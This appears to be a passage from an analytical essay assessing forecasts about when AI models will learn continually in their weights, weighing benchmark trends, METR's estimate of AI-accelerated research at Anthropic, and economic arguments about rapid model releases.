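Laboratories were still releasing numbered versions of their models in late November 2026. Mowshowitz mentions OpenAI's Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2 and Anthropic's Fable 5.2. The weights behind a numbered version could still change, but no leading laboratory is known to sell a model whose weights keep learning from each customer's work. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (August 2026), Patel still wrote of continual learning as yet to come.

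Douglas's prediction was partly right if he meant that models would learn usefully from experience by any mechanism, but it failed if he meant a widely used model that keeps learning in its weights without losing old abilities. By October, Opus 5.5 had begun to improve with practice in Epoch's board-game test. But the benefit soon faded, and nobody has shown an agent improving over months in a job, so "satisfying" seems too strong a word for the progress so far.

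Patel's prediction for 2026 is more precise about the feature's name than about what the feature would do. It looks wrong so far if read literally, since none of the leading laboratories is known to have released a major feature called continual learning. It did better as a prediction of partial progress, because Cursor now trains Composer on users' reactions every few hours and the larger laboratories' models make better use of their notes.

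Mowshowitz predicted in February 2026 that skills and context would largely solve the problem, and that this would be clear within the year. They have solved much of it for programming, where an agent can read old code and test its work. The evidence is inconclusive for a job like that of Patel's video editor. *Prosaic Continual Learning* made a more modest forecast, which is on track. It predicted that notes would become "quite useful" over 2026 and 2027 as models got better at using them and at finding information in long contexts.

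Even carefully written terms can be hard to judge, as another prediction market shows. Manifold's *Will there by a major breakthrough in LLM continual learning before 2027?* stood at 39% in October 2025. It counts better learning from context, so a model with fixed weights could qualify. But the improvement must come from a major new idea, not just from more scaling, and the public must be able to use models built on it. Opus 5.5's better results might qualify, but Anthropic publishes too little about its training for outsiders to tell what caused them.

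The prediction of daily updates in *AI 2027* isn't due until next month, but Kokotajlo had already said in December 2025 that he expected the process to take longer than in the scenario. What is known about Anthropic's internal models also counts against the prediction. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, three of them finished training in July, in August or September, and in September or October. These were separate runs in quick succession rather than one continuous run. The difference would be smaller if Anthropic had trained each model from the previous one's weights, but it hasn't disclosed whether it did.

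### Extending the trend in benchmarks

In ByteDance's EdgeBench experiments, the amount that leading agents improved in two hours doubled about every three months from one model to the next. It is tempting to turn this into a date. A new employee works about 1,000 hours in six months, 83 times as long as ByteDance's 12-hour runs. If the time over which agents could keep learning also doubled every three months, it would reach 1,000 hours after 6.4 doublings:

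log₂(1,000 / 12) × 3 months ≈ 19 months

Counting from July 2026, this gives early 2028, close to the more optimistic forecasts. But ByteDance measured how many points an agent gained in a fixed time, not how long it could keep learning. Those gains also can't keep doubling, because a gain of 10 points out of 100 would exceed the maximum after four doublings.

Epoch's results are even harder to extrapolate, because the change between July and October came with new models and Epoch revised the test during that time. Both benchmarks also measure learning from context, so rising scores would be a reason to expect models to keep fixed weights for longer.

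### Comparing earlier changes in training

Patel chose 2032 partly because GPT-1, OpenAI's first model of the kind, had come out only seven years before he wrote, and another seven seemed long enough for someone to find a way for models to learn on the job.

Patel's later essay compares continual learning with in-context learning, which developers have been improving since GPT-3. If continual learning develops the same way, it will improve through a long series of partial versions, and no one will solve it in a particular year. He therefore doubts that the first company to make progress would gain a runaway lead. Its rivals could try the feature, work out how it was built and soon copy it.

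Reasoning models suggest a more abrupt change. Patel points out that training a model on mathematics and coding problems with checkable answers seems simple in hindsight, yet almost two years passed between GPT-4 and o1. Epoch AI finds that, on three of four measures, reasoning models brought a one-off jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. Several other accelerating curves also fit the individual measures well, so the exact growth rate is uncertain. Still, someone extending the benchmark trends of early 2024 would have missed the change.

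The history of catastrophic forgetting is more discouraging. Researchers have known about the problem since 1989, and developers still manage it mostly with replay. Sutton thinks this is about to change. According to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he and Javed, his former student, have founded a company called Oak Lab to build agents that learn continuously. In the same piece, he calls forgetting "totally curable" with their methods. *Are we in a continual learning overhang* also argues that lasting changes to the weights may be closer than people assume, if recent techniques work at larger scale. Published experiments have not yet shown that they do.

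These comparisons suggest anything from a sudden advance to decades of slow work, but they are all poor guides to how quickly lasting updates during use would spread. Reinforcement learning, like the other stages developers have added since GPT-1, could take place before release, so a company could adopt it without changing how it served its models or what it tested. Lasting updates during use would require changes to both, so they would probably spread more slowly than reasoning did, even after someone found a good method.

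### AI that speeds up AI research

Kokotajlo's case for an early date depends on AI speeding up research. In a comment on Patel's December essay, he accepts for the sake of argument that continual learning is 10 to 20 years away at the current pace. He thinks that if AI systems can do nearly all the programming and much of the analysis of experiments within a few years, the remaining 5 to 15 years of work could take only 1 to 3.

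Patel finds this hard to believe. He argues that people have worked on the problem for most of a century, and he doubts that an automated researcher without a child's basic ability to learn would solve it. He also notes that the laboratories pay to train models on particular office tasks, such as making slides, which would be a waste if they expected models to pick up such skills on the job soon. Kokotajlo replies that AI systems only have to speed up the usual process of research. This seems right, since engineers design aircraft without being able to fly. And teaching a model a common skill once may be cheaper than having every copy learn it separately, as Patel partly concedes.

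The best evidence on how much AI speeds up research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on November 5. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 of its employees. According to the result quoted in The Indian Express, the models' scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At the earlier rate, that year's progress would have taken about two years. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation hadn't caused the acceleration, and concluded that AI had caused most of it.

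The confidence interval leaves out some of the uncertainty. METR thinks the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate varies from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate progress in ordinary work. Progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster.

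The share of the acceleration that comes from AI is even harder to estimate. METR tentatively puts it at about 80%. If that applies to the extra 0.9 in the main result, AI alone raised the pace to about 1.7 times its earlier level. Employees who used Anthropic's best internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. METR treated this as very weak evidence because the figures came from informal polls and one person's productivity isn't the same as a whole company's progress. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines Lab, explained to Patel in September that the two differ because a model may write far more code than a person, but researchers are still held back by whatever it does badly, such as judging or checking its own work.

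Outsiders can't properly check METR's conclusions, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish said that publishing that evidence could have shown other companies how to go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but said it was hard to tell exactly how much.

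The result surprised some well-informed forecasters. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors) notes that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Mowshowitz also puts the measured pace several months ahead of the one in the *AI 2027* scenario. The scenario therefore seems to have underestimated the pace of research, but the daily updates it placed in January 2027 have yet to appear, so faster research hasn't so far produced continual learning.

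METR's estimate can still show how much a given speed-up would shorten the wait. If the work would take Y years at the old pace, a steady speed-up of s reduces this to Y/s. If the speed-up starts at s and doubles every year, the wait is:

t = log₂(1 + Y ln 2 / s)

| Years of work at the old pace | Steady 1.3 times | Steady 1.9 times | Steady 3 times | 1.9 times, doubling every year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
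| 5 | 3.8 | 2.6 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 7.7 | 5.3 | 3.3 | 2.2 |
| 15 | 11.5 | 7.9 | 5.0 | 2.7 |

The last column is the only one whose whole range falls within Kokotajlo's one to three years, so his argument depends on the acceleration continuing. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months. But its understanding of possible bottlenecks changed several times during the study, and Infobae reports that METR has little confidence in this conclusion.

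The table also assumes that work on continual learning speeds up as much as progress on the benchmarks does. Some of it probably will, because a researcher can test a new remedy for forgetting within days. But to find out whether an agent becomes a better editor over six months, someone may have to use it for six months and judge the results, and more programming help does little to shorten that.

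### Why faster progress could cut either way

Faster research could end fixed weights sooner by producing the missing methods, and competition could then spread them quickly. In his August predictions, Patel notes that Anthropic used Mythos internally from February 2026 but released it to the public only in June. If models learned mainly from use, a company that delayed this long would lose four months of learning while a rival's weaker model improved. Once one company had a working method, the others would be under pressure to adopt it and to release their best models earlier.

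But faster progress also makes it less worthwhile to train a particular model on a customer's work. Suppose this training improves a model as much as three months of general progress did at the old pace. At 1.9 times that pace, a new base model catches up in about seven weeks. The customer must then repeat the training on the new model or stay with an older one. Mowshowitz uses this argument to support keeping what a model learns in notes, which a new model can read immediately. The economist Samuel Hammond argued in February 2026 that as long as companies release smarter base models every few months, lasting changes to a model's weights may add little to what it can learn from context.

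This applies best to general skill. A new base model may draft contracts better, but it won't have learned why a particular client rejected the last draft. If that knowledge can be written down in notes and passed to the next model, rapid releases could keep the present pattern going for years. But if much of it is too subtle to write down, as Patel believes, customers will lose something they value with each new release, and demand for models whose weights keep updating after deployment will grow even while base models improve quickly.

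Kokotajlo suggests another possibility: a company's AI agents could manage its training as a group. Thousands of copies could notice from customers' complaints that they lacked a skill, build practice tasks for it and train the next version. Each new skill might take 1,000 times as much data as a person needs, but with so many copies collecting it, the group would still learn faster than people do. From outside, this would look like continual learning, although each released version would still have fixed weights. Kokotajlo notes that this wouldn't work for a skill like winning a war, because nobody can send 1,000 copies into 1,000 different wars.

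### Signs that the pattern is ending

These developments would be better evidence than the name a company gives to a feature:

| Sign | Feature it would end | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A leading laboratory sells a model that automatically keeps weight changes from each customer's work | Fixed weights and the shared copy | None known |
| A leading laboratory updates its main model from use every day | Fixed weights, in practice | None known; Cursor's Composer comes closest |
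| A model keeps improving for months after release, with no new version and with its notes removed | Fixed weights | None known |
| A model competes with the best after gaining most of its knowledge in use | Offline knowledge | None known |

Customers could check the first sign themselves. The baker who prefers kilograms could delete her saved notes, turn off the memory feature and start a new conversation. If the model still used kilograms for her supplier but not for other customers' suppliers, the lesson would probably be stored in weights specific to her. She would need to repeat the test several times, because the model might choose kilograms by chance.

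Large organizations would probably be the first to get private copies of a model whose weights keep learning, because they have enough simultaneous conversations to fill a batch. Patel estimates that a model such as DeepSeek V3 needs more than 2,400 conversations at once to use the hardware fully, and that one person with a private copy might pay more than 100 times as much per token.

Changes in how companies sell AI would be weaker evidence. Patel notes that a programmer can now switch from OpenAI's Codex to Claude Code mid-project and lose nothing. If switching became difficult, the reason might be that models were storing lessons that customers couldn't take with them. He also expects laboratories to offer discounts to businesses that let models train on their sessions, and perhaps to withhold their best models from those that don't. But a laboratory could use the same sessions to train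 the next fixed version of its model.

The first clear sign may not be public. A laboratory could let a model learn continuously from its staff's work long before selling such a product, while customers still used models with fixed weights. Outsiders might find out only if an evaluator with the kind of access METR had at Anthropic were free to publish the finding.
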